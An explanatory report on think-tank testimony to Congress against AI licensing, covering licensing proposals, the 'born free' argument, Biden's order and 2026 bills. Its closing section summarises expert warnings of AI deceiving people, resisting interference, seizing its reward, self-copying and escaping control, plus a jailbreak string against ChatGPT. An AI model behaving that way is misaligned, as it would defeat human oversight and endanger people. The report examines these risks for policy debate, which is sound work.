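# ITIF and R Street testimony to Congress against AI licensing, 2023 to 2025

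## Who testified, and the premise they shared

From 2023 to 2025, the United States Congress held many hearings on artificial intelligence. A recurring question was whether a company should need the government's permission before it builds or releases a powerful AI system, a requirement usually called AI licensing. Fellows of two Washington think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and the R Street Institute, were among the most consistent opponents of licensing. They asked Congress to rely on existing laws and agencies, doubted that fear of catastrophe should drive policy, and wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Adam Thierer of R Street appeared most often. Daniel Castro, Hodan Omaar and Joseph Coniglio spoke for ITIF, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute were allies.

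### The licensing proposals of 2023

The best-known proposal for the AI licensing they opposed came from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Testifying before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*).

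Altman gave more detail about the design under questioning, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records his answers in full. A new agency would issue the licences and could revoke them. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and outside experts would audit the results. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set the licensing threshold was by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. He preferred to set it by what a model can do, and suggested two candidates, changing a person's beliefs or behavior and helping to create novel biological agents. Startups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for when AI approached artificial general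 intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, rather than for the models of 2023.

Several senators were open to licensing AI or creating an agency to regulate it. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence. Peter Welch said Congress "absolutely" had to have an agency, and Richard Durbin hoped for one. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted systems to pass a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's for drugs, before they reached 100 million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for risky uses of AI instead, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Senator Josh Hawley worried that agencies "usually get captured" by the interests they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue.

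Four months later, Hawley himself backed a licensing plan. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that he and Senator Richard Blumenthal announced a framework for a future bill on 8 September. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies whose models serve high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. Both would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, which partly addressed Hawley's point about capture. The framework also kept his proposal for lawsuits, as a private right of action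 for people harmed by AI.

The framework reached much further than Altman's plan. It covered models like GPT-4, which was already on the market, and facial-recognition systems, which can be small, cheap and far from the frontier. An objection to licensing thousands of ordinary products therefore applies more to the framework than to a threshold that would cover a handful of laboratories. This distinction matters when reading testimony against "licensing" in general.

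Licensing also had support outside that committee. CSET, a Georgetown University center on security and technology, says its director told a House committee in June 2023 that a new body might be needed "to license AI software". Congress has not enacted a licensing regime. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that focuses on reporting duties and mandatory outside audits for frontier developers, and would also override some state law.

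### Two institutes with different ideas of government

On the day Altman testified, Castro gave the opposite advice. He argued in ITIF's *Congress Is Falling Behind on AI* (2023) that Congress should be "hands off" because nobody yet knew which problems the market, self-regulation or social norms would solve. The same item describes ITIF as "industry-funded".

ITIF studies technology and productivity, and says its purpose is to promote policies that speed up innovation and growth. It has never been a small-government group. At a Senate hearing in December 2017, Castro called for a national AI strategy with more federal research money, training and immigration measures, public datasets and official tracking of how fast businesses adopt AI (New and Castro, *Congressional Testimony for “Digital Decision-Making”*). He wanted sector-specific rules and enforcement only where a firm had caused tangible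 harm, and he warned against Europe's approach. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, still argues from productivity. According to ITIF, he told a House roundtable in April 2026 that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would make the American economy 22 percent larger by 2045. That figure follows from compounding the extra point over two decades, but it is uncertain whether AI will deliver it.

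R Street's stated mission is to promote free markets and limited, effective government, and Thierer is much less supportive of federal steering than ITIF. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him dismissing both "industrial policy gimmicks" and export controls: "We won't beat China by copying China." The two institutes agree on which burdens Washington should not impose on AI companies but disagree about what support it should give them.

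Thierer's written statements of May and June 2025 do not name R Street's donors, and he was not required to name them. House rules make outside witnesses disclose certain federal grants and foreign-government payments, but not corporate gifts. The hearing papers alone don't show how much of either institute's budget comes from firms with a stake in the outcome. Commercial interest doesn't neatly separate the two camps, since Altman asked for his own company's products to be licensed while IBM resisted a new agency.

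The AI Insight Forums were nine closed Senate meetings in 2023, whose guests submitted written statements but gave no sworn testimony. Castro's and Omaar's entries below are forum statements. Castro's hearing testimony on AI dates from 2017, well before this period.

| Date | Speaker | Venue | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nov 2023 | Castro (ITIF) | Senate AI Insight Forum | Forum statement | Privacy and liability |
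| 6 Dec 2023 | Omaar (ITIF) | Senate AI Insight Forum | Forum statement | Risk and "doomsday scenarios" |
| 21 Mar 2024 | Thierer (R Street) | House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity and technology | Hearing testimony | President Biden's AI executive order |
| 4 June 2024 | Thierer | Joint Economic Committee | Hearing testimony | AI and economic growth |
| 2 Apr 2025 | Coniglio (ITIF) | House Judiciary subcommittee on antitrust | Hearing testimony | Competition in AI |
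| 8 Apr 2025 | Thierer | House Science subcommittee on research | Hearing testimony | DeepSeek and China |
| 21 May 2025 | Thierer | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on commerce | Hearing testimony | European and state AI rules |
| 5 June 2025 | Thierer | House Oversight Committee | Hearing testimony | Government use of AI |
| 18 Sept 2025 | Thierer | House Judiciary subcommittee on courts and AI | Hearing testimony | National policy and state laws |

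Thierer's frequent appearances partly reflect Republican control of the House throughout 2024 and 2025, since the majority party on a House committee picks most of the witnesses. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) page lists Thierer, Huddleston and Chilson as witnesses for the March 2024 hearing, along with a single minority witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. The DeepSeek panel was more mixed. The House Science Committee Democrats' *DeepSeek* (2025) page lists Thierer with Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University.

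### "Born free"

Nearly all of this testimony relies on an account of 1990s technology policy. Thierer (2024) writes in *White House Overreach on AI* that Congress and the Clinton administration made a bipartisan choice to let digital technology be "born free". Entrepreneurs could launch products without asking permission, and government dealt with problems as they arose, through flexible remedies and negotiation with the parties involved. He traces this approach to the Clinton White House's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. He argues that it led to American dominance and concludes that AI should be treated the same way.

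Thierer offers two main pieces of evidence: the size of the US digital economy and the global rank of its companies. *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* cites figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that compiles the national accounts, which put the digital economy at over $4 trillion of gross output, $1.3 trillion in pay and 8.9 million jobs in 2022. Gross output makes the sector look larger than the other available measures do, because it counts sales from one firm to another as well as final products. The bureau's figure for value added, the measure comparable to GDP, was about $2.6 trillion, still a tenth of the economy. On rank, the paper says that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American in early 2024.

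In June 2025, Thierer (2025) extended the argument to the government as a customer in *The Federal Government In The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*. Federal agencies spend over $100 billion a year on information technology and cybersecurity, about 80 percent of it on keeping old systems running. He urged Congress to fund modernization, simplify purchasing and hire people who understand AI. He also said that early internet firms never faced fifty "State Computer Commissions", and that a patchwork of state AI rules would raise the price of what agencies buy. The estimates he cited deserve some caution because of who produced them. Accenture, a consultancy that sells such projects, estimated that AI could bring the government up to $532 billion a year in productivity by 2028. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade association, claimed that overriding state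 rules would improve the federal balance sheet by up to $269 billion over ten years.

The history is less settled than the testimony implies. Senators at the Altman hearing drew the opposite lesson from the same years. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, was part of the light-touch approach. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Durbin summed up the old attitude as "Get out of the way" and listed child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales among the results. He said, "I'm not sure I'm happy with the outcome," and Altman agreed.

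The two men disagreed about whether giant companies are the right measure of the policy's success, though neither disputed that the policy produced them. Thierer's figures cover output and market share, so they can't settle whether the policy caused harm. "Free" is also an incomplete description of the policy, because Section 230's grant of legal immunity is a policy favor as well as an absence of rules. Altman told Graham that OpenAI did not claim Section 230's protection.

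### Does light regulation explain the gap with Europe?

Thierer used Europe as a comparison, telling the Commerce subcommittee in May 2025 that it had chosen heavy rules and "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". A year earlier he had said it was difficult to name any European firm among the largest. He slightly overstated the case, since the ranking he cited goes by stock-market value, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, was comfortably inside the top 25. Europe does lag far behind, though, and the dispute is about why.

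At the DeepSeek hearing, Representative Brian Babin asked Thierer whether investment or permissive rules matter more for AI. According to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, Thierer replied that both are necessary, but that permissive rules attract the investment. His argument depends on that link, and comparing two economies can't establish it alone, because they differ in so many other ways.

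The timing is a problem for his argument. Amazon, Google and Facebook all started between 1994 and 2004. Europe had a data-protection directive from 1995, so its internet firms were not entirely free of regulation when they started, but the rules that American critics most often attack came long after the American lead was established. The GDPR, Europe's general privacy regulation, took effect in 2018, and the AI Act became law in 2024.

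Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that factors other than regulation account for most of the gap. Europe's market is split by language and national law, its capital markets are shallow, its bankruptcy laws punish failure, and it has been worse at attracting foreign talent. Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, also stresses fragmentation and scarce risk capital, though Draghi blames regulatory burden as well, especially for young firms.

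There is good evidence for a narrower version of Thierer's claim, that rules can reduce the number of new entrants. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave Google's app store, and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. As Thierer also says, such compliance costs are hardest on small developers. This evidence is far from showing that rules are why Europe has no Google, and Thierer's own agenda, which calls for foreign talent and abundant energy, leaves plenty of room for rival explanations.

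### The argument from China

The argument's urgency comes from competition with China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Thierer (2024) told the Joint Economic Committee in June 2024 that American developers were still ahead, and that if "fear-based policies" slowed them, "then China wins". He said it would have been a "Sputnik moment" if a Chinese company had released a major generative model first, a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

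In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-source model that competed with leading American ones at a reportedly lower cost. Thierer (2025), in *DeepSeek*, headed his opening remarks in April "China Has Caught Up" and admitted that he was stunned. The R Street Institute reports that his "nightmare scenario" was the United States ceding the field and Chinese models becoming the world's standard, spreading censorship and surveillance. He proposed an eight-part program that included support for open-source AI, competitive energy markets, recruitment of foreign scientists, better-trained agencies, and a federal override of state AI rules or a moratorium on them.

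Members of both parties shared the alarm, but not all of them reached his conclusion. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, called targeted export controls necessary but insufficient, and emphasized research, infrastructure and people. Thierer doubted that trade restrictions could contain Chinese progress at all.

The larger difficulty is that China doesn't fit the "born free" story well. Since August 2023 its government has required public generative-AI services that could sway opinion to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms, which is closer to licensing than anything in American federal law. DeepSeek still caught up, so a country can impose prior controls on AI and remain competitive. Chinese firms might have moved faster without the controls, which also come with political censorship that no American witness was defending. Thierer's China argument therefore needs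 an estimate of how much a particular American rule would slow American developers. He warns of losing to China throughout his May 2025 statement but gives no such estimate for a licence limited to the few companies at the frontier.

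## The case against licences and a new AI agency

R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, an essay by Thierer and Chilson, came out in June 2023, three weeks after Altman asked the Senate to require licences. It is the fullest version of the think tanks' case, and Thierer cited it in his written testimony of March 2024.

In their essay, Thierer and Chilson write that Congress creates a specialist agency when a problem calls for expertise that neither Congress nor any existing agency has. They argue that AI fails this test because it is a general-purpose form of computing that every industry uses. Judging the risks of a driving system requires knowledge of transport, which is little help with police software or music. They accept that the technical knowledge has a common core and that there may be "some advantage" in collecting it in one place, but they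 say dozens of agencies already have the policy expertise. A regulator of every use of AI would therefore have to make rules for the whole economy. They call such a body a "shadow legislator" that would replace Congress and parts of many other agencies.

Their other main objection is regulatory capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. They think the danger is greatest when an agency regulates a single industry, because the agency and the established firms both dislike disruption. Companies that help draft the first rules can favor requirements that only they can afford. Thierer and Chilson expected this to benefit today's leading AI companies and hurt open-source developers.

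They wanted a sectoral approach, which leaves AI to the agencies that already regulate each field. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can already remove unsafe products from the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and its state counterparts police deceptive practices, and Thierer's 2024 statement adds civil rights law and the courts. The essay also cites the government's 2.1 million civilian workers and more than 430 departments, though these figures don't show that any department can test an AI model. Thierer and Chilson would allow new rules once someone has identified a serious risk that existing powers don't cover, and they would first look to strengthen an agency with experience in that industry.

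### ITIF on liability and competition

ITIF's fellows supported the same conclusion with other arguments, though they did not discuss licences in these two appearances. Castro relied on what ITIF calls the "technology panic cycle" in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on “Privacy and Liability”* (November 2023). In this cycle, critics exaggerate the risks of a new technology and alarm grows, then subsides as courts clarify the law, businesses respond to complaints and consumers come to see the benefits. Castro thought generative AI was approaching "the height of hysteria" and warned Congress against rushing.

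Castro had good reason to say that many of the privacy problems are older than AI. Search engines exposed credit-card numbers long before chatbots could, and a famous portrait of Abraham Lincoln has his head on another politician's body. Castro therefore asked for laws that apply regardless of the tool, including a general privacy law and a federal ban on distributing intimate images without consent. Congress enacted such a ban, which also covers AI fakes, in the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The cycle is much less useful for deciding which fears to ignore. By Castro's own account, some fears fade because courts and companies act on them, so the fact that they fade is a poor argument for doing nothing.

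Castro wanted liability law to focus on operators, the businesses that deploy an AI system, rather than on the developers of the underlying model. The same model may run a customer-service chatbot and a medical tool, and the operator of each is better placed to foresee what can go wrong. He also argued that online services should not become liable merely for using AI to do what they did before. A search engine is not liable for a defamatory snippet from someone else's page, and he asked Congress to amend Section 230 to give an AI summary of that page similar protection.

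Thierer went further in a list of principles attached to his March 2024 statement, where he said that Section 230 would "optimally" extend to new AI systems. This fits awkwardly with the statement's reliance on courts and the common law to deal with unforeseen risks, because courts can't do that for claims that Congress has told them to dismiss. The conflict is only partial, since Section 230 concerns information that other people supply and would not protect the maker of a faulty driving system. But a legislator who relies on lawsuits instead of licences would want to know which lawsuits the extension would still allow.

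In *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence Trends* (April 2025), Coniglio called the AI industry "highly competitive" and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had flourished partly through partnerships with large technology firms. He opposed tougher antitrust law, but he also rejected the view that AI changes too fast for antitrust to matter. If he is right about the industry, a badly designed licence could damage a healthy market. He was less worried about concentration than Thierer and Chilson were. In his view, concentration does no harm when it comes from lower costs that reduce prices, and it often encourages innovation. His position is compatible with theirs only if they are objecting to concentration that regulation causes.

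### The hearing on President Biden's order

On 21 March 2024, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the previous October. Section 4.2 of the order required companies developing models with more than 10^26 computing operations to notify the government and report the results of their safety tests. A company that had filed its reports could release its model without waiting for an answer, so the order did not create a licence. Huddleston nevertheless described the order as a shift toward a "more permissioned" approach, and Thierer told the subcommittee that it treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

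The witnesses focused on the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act. This Korean War-era law lets the president direct industry to supply what national defense needs. Thierer said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by using a law meant to encourage production to restrain it. When Representative Tim Burchett asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information." Chilson argued that the act did not authorize Section 4.2 because the country faced no shortage of AI, the reporting would not produce more of it, and the president could not use the act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills.

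Some of the testimony overstated the case. Huddleston said that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, but the order asked for the results of the companies' own tests. When Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the act to extract information from companies, Thierer said he was not aware of it. The Commerce Department has used the act for decades to make companies answer surveys about their industries. Those surveys measure the country's capacity to produce, so Chilson's narrower complaint that safety oversight is a different purpose still holds.

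Turner Lee, the Democrats' witness, described the order as "preparation" rather than overreach. She said that it followed a long series of voluntary frameworks and company commitments, and that clear baselines would help businesses innovate by giving them certainty. She also reminded members that most of the order had nothing to do with the Defense Production Act and covered areas such as the AI workforce, research and the agencies' own use of AI. Chilson and Thierer had approved of some of those parts.

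She was less convincing on the law. Asked whether a president could use the same reasoning to demand plans from any new industry, she replied that the White House had acted "in absence of congressional action" and that Congress should legislate. Representative Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, said more bluntly that none of the 28 bills had passed and that the president had an obligation to fill the vacuum. Congress's inaction is a reason to want the power, but it doesn't show that a 1950 statute grants it. Turner Lee also agreed with Representative William Timmons that the order left it unclear how the government would enforce the reporting rules.

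Two practical objections from the hearing also apply to licensing. Nancy Mace, who chaired the subcommittee, asked whether the Commerce Department could protect AI companies' secrets when hackers had got into its secretary's email. Thierer and Chilson said no, and Turner Lee said yes. Chilson also predicted that some companies would keep their models artificially small to stay below the reporting threshold. He named no company that had done so, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the prediction could be tested. The argument over the Defense Production Act was about presidential power, so it doesn't apply to a licence that Congress creates.

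### How far the argument reaches

The "shadow legislator" argument is strong against an agency with authority over every use of AI, but much weaker against the licence Altman described, which would apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A highway-safety engineer has no special insight into the dangers Altman wanted to test for. Testing for them takes the technical knowledge that Thierer and Chilson concede has a common core. One team can also test a model once, before many businesses build on it.

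Their argument that no new agency is necessary is stronger, because Congress could assign licensing to an existing body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. Many people in the 2023 debate treated the licence and the agency as a single proposal, so they often took an objection to one as an objection to both.

Regulatory capture is a serious worry even for a narrow licence. An agency that oversees a handful of very rich companies will depend on them for information and recruits. A high threshold would spare most startups at first, but a challenger that grew large enough to compete would face rules that its rivals had helped to write. At the March 2024 hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, who had spent 20 years in healthcare software, drew a parallel with electronic medical records, where he said federal criteria had shut down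 many suppliers and left something close to a duopoly. Thierer agreed that this was bad for doctors and patients. Burlison's is only one participant's account, but the mechanism is plausible.

Altman's record is mixed evidence for the claim that licensing protects incumbents. When he asked for licences in 2023, critics could say that the market leader wanted to keep competitors out. By May 2025 he had largely abandoned the idea. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said that it would be "disastrous". Cruz's wording was loaded, and the answer does not strictly exclude a light licence for a few models, but it was far from Altman's position two years earlier. The change weakens the claim, because if licensing reliably helped incumbents, the best-known one should have kept asking for it.

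A more basic problem with relying on recalls is that they can't always retrieve a model or undo the harm it has done. Recalls work for cars because the manufacturer can find and replace the defective part before most of the cars crash. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it even faster. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and no agency can get them all back. Nor can withdrawing a model undo a theft of medical records or an epidemic. The FTC has ordered companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, so existing law has some reach, but those orders came after long investigations. For limited and reversible harms, acting afterwards usually does less damage than making everyone wait. The case for checking first rests on harms that are large or irreversible, and the essay's list of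 recall powers doesn't address those.

Some academics who are not opposed to regulation share the think tanks' doubts about whether the government could check AI competently. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA at Harvard, and Carson Ezell examined the drug model in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They argue that this model would fit frontier AI badly if it were simply copied. The boundaries of an AI product are harder to define than those of a drug, which is a fixed compound. Regulators can't reliably estimate the odds of some harms, risks may spread beyond the user, and several companies may share in building and deploying one system. Carpenter and Ezell still think that better testing methods and lessons from milder forms of AI regulation could make approval workable.

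Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues are similarly cautious in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Licensing requires a standard, and they find that proposals often promise safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy together when these goals can conflict. They also warn that licensing could reduce competition, and that changing laws not specific to AI would sometimes address a harm better. Thierer and Chilson could endorse all of this, but Guha and colleagues disagree with them about what the government should do in the meantime. They favor measures that would give it more information about risks, such as reporting of harmful incidents, while the Biden order's critics had also objected to handing over information.

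### "Just like an FDA drug"

The drug comparison returned in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order on future AI models. Under the order, models that might create security vulnerabilities would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), the aim was to protect business and government networks from the cyber risks of models like Anthropic's Mythos. Hassett was describing pre-market approval, the form of licensing in which a company must show that each product is safe before selling it.

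Chilson and Thierer replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Chilson's newsletter, Out of Control. Their main example is beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. They say the FDA approved the beta-blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite expert estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. They blame officials' incentives, because officials face criticism when an approved drug hurts someone but not when patients die waiting for a good one. They argue that delaying a frontier model could do even more damage, because the model might have sped up work across the whole economy.

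The point about incentives is good, but the same class of drugs also shows that caution can prevent injuries. Practolol, another beta-blocker, went on sale in Britain in 1970. It damaged the eyes and abdominal linings of some patients, and its maker withdrew it a few years later. The FDA had never approved it. Any fair count has to weigh the deaths from delay against the injuries that delay prevented, and Chilson and Thierer don't do this for drugs or for AI.

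They also contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model often stays current. The drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work and trials. The FDA's target for a standard review is about ten months, but on their figures even that would use up most of a model's useful life. The length of a review therefore matters more than whether the regulator is called an FDA.

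Their newest argument is constitutional. They write that AI systems produce speech, so a rule requiring approval in advance looks like a prior restraint, the kind of censorship American courts treat with the most suspicion. A federal appeals court gave this argument some support in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), when it held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But the court also gave the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses, so a rule would be more likely to survive if it targeted a model's ability to break into networks rather than the opinions in its output.

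The administration soon retreated. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, promised to empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make such vetting compulsory. Chilson had made a similar argument against Biden's order. On 2 June Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary framework. Developers may give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order bars using the framework to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

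This was close to what Chilson and Thierer had asked for, since their reply supported voluntary testing and early access for cybersecurity defenders. But it did not follow the sectoral approach, because the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their abilities. *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, points out that a model has not passed a safety review just because an intelligence agency gets it first.

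Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would require approval before advanced models are released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a full-on licensing regime". A new regulator inside the Commerce Department would run it and rely on independent verification organizations to evaluate the models. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

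The bill avoids some of what the 2023 essay criticised. It covers advanced models and leaves hiring software and medical devices to others, and its regulator would sit in an existing department. That regulator could still be captured, and so could the verifiers. If developers could choose and pay the verifiers, the verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient that credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. Approval before release also does not address harm that a model causes inside the company that built it. Hashim and colleagues report that under a rival House draft, the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally.

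Thierer and Chilson's original objections apply with more force to another proposal, the Ban Superintelligence Act. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez back the Act. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and the worst violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The department's secretary would decide what counts as advanced and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

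## How they answered warnings of catastrophe

Most proposals to license frontier models rest on the fear that an advanced AI system could do enormous, irreversible harm. Fellows of ITIF and R Street seldom had to answer that fear in front of the experts who hold it. The clearest exception was the Senate's AI Insight Forum of 6 December 2023, which focused on risk and "doomsday scenarios".

*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 17 guests, including Omaar, who represented ITIF. The most worried were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. OpenAI and Anthropic each sent someone. The sceptics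 included Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, gave each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the odds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end in disaster or turn out well. Bourgon's p(doom) was a double-digit percentage. Russell rejected the question on the grounds that people will decide how AI turns out and are not "just trying to predict the weather". Omaar avoided giving a number. She told Miller that she put the odds in about the same range as those of other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as physicists making a black hole in a particle accelerator.

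The two camps also suspected each other's motives. Russell said the guests who put the danger at zero were almost all people with a financial interest in AI. In his written statement, Ng accused large companies of spreading fear to win rules that keep competitors out, and nonprofits of spreading it to raise money. According to Miller's sources, people in the room quickly dismissed the idea that the alarm was a bid for regulatory capture. Motives are a poor guide here, since Jared Kaplan, whose company Anthropic sells AI models, still asked the Senate to prepare for dangerous ones.

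### The case for alarm

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, argues that if people give a capable machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, it may achieve that objective at their expense. He calls this the King Midas problem. His early example is the social media algorithm that maximizes clicks and learns to manipulate its users. A more intelligent system could also block human interference, acquire resources and deceive people if that served its objective. He thinks language models make the problem worse because developers train them to imitate people and can't tell which human goals the models pick up.

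*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) gives three ways an AI system could end up with a harmful goal. Someone could instruct it to preserve itself above all else. Its developers' safety constraints could fail, as when researchers found a string of characters that got ChatGPT to answer any question. Or training could go wrong, because developers reward a model for good behavior but can't check what goal it has learned, and a capable enough system might seize control of the reward itself. Bengio also worries that people will gradually hand over control as companies and armies rely on AI to keep up with rivals. He admits that no one can be fully confident about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory.

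Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, gave the strongest warning. He called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to align its goals with people's. His main reason was that developers "grow" modern AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they don't understand why the systems behave as they do. He also said the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, agreed that those systems were no imminent concern and thought later ones might be easy to make safe.

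Bengio and Russell wanted developers to show that a powerful system was safe before releasing it, and Bourgon wanted a new office to license frontier development. Russell conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement and proposed starting with a few "red lines", including a ban on systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. Bourgon also asked for a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition that would refuse to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe.

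### Omaar and the black hole

Schumer had asked his guests to drop the usual comparisons with electricity and nuclear power, and Omaar did have a different one. Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, first set out three routes to existential harm, by which she meant the destruction of humanity or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential:

- **Accident:** developers unwittingly build a system whose goals don't match human values, and it launches military weapons, or refuses to.
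- **Misuse:** a rogue state or terrorist group uses advanced AI to do harm, for example by tricking language models into revealing how to design a deadly pathogen.
- **Structural disruption:** AI upsets a balance that keeps the peace. A system that could assess an enemy's ability to retaliate might undermine nuclear deterrence and make war more likely.

This is a fair account of what the safety experts feared. Omaar objected to how people described it. The investor Ian Hogarth had popularized the phrase "God-like AI" in the Financial Times that April, and she thought such language was meant to frighten people. Critics of genetic engineering and artificial insemination had also accused scientists of "playing God". She had a point about the phrase, and Schumer himself spoke of a "digital god" that morning. But none of Bengio, Russell and Bourgon's arguments depend on it.

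Omaar compared warnings about AI to earlier fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Some people thought the collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, which didn't happen. Omaar argued that it would have been wrong to halt physics over a possible disaster, but added that the absence of a catastrophe doesn't make oversight unnecessary.

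The comparison leaves out how physicists answered the fear. Cosmic rays, many with more energy than the collider can produce, have been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. This argument had one gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap in 2008 by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes and have also survived. Giddings had co-written the 2001 paper that Omaar quotes, which predicted that colliders might become "black hole factories". CERN published its safety review before it switched the collider on.

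AI developers have no comparable record of survival to point to, because nature hasn't been running smarter-than-human machines for billions of years. The nearest substitute is the record of earlier AI models, but it is least useful for the serious problems, many of which Kaplan expected to appear only in systems near human level. Developers can test each new model, but only in the situations the test designers thought of.

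In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng said that asking him to show AI can't cause extinction was like asking him to prove a negative. Instead he offered a rough estimate for the next hundred years. He gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it gains the means to do it. Multiplied together, these make 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The figures are his own judgment, and the second is the weakest. Companies train their models in similar ways, so if one leading system goes badly wrong, the others are more likely to share the fault.

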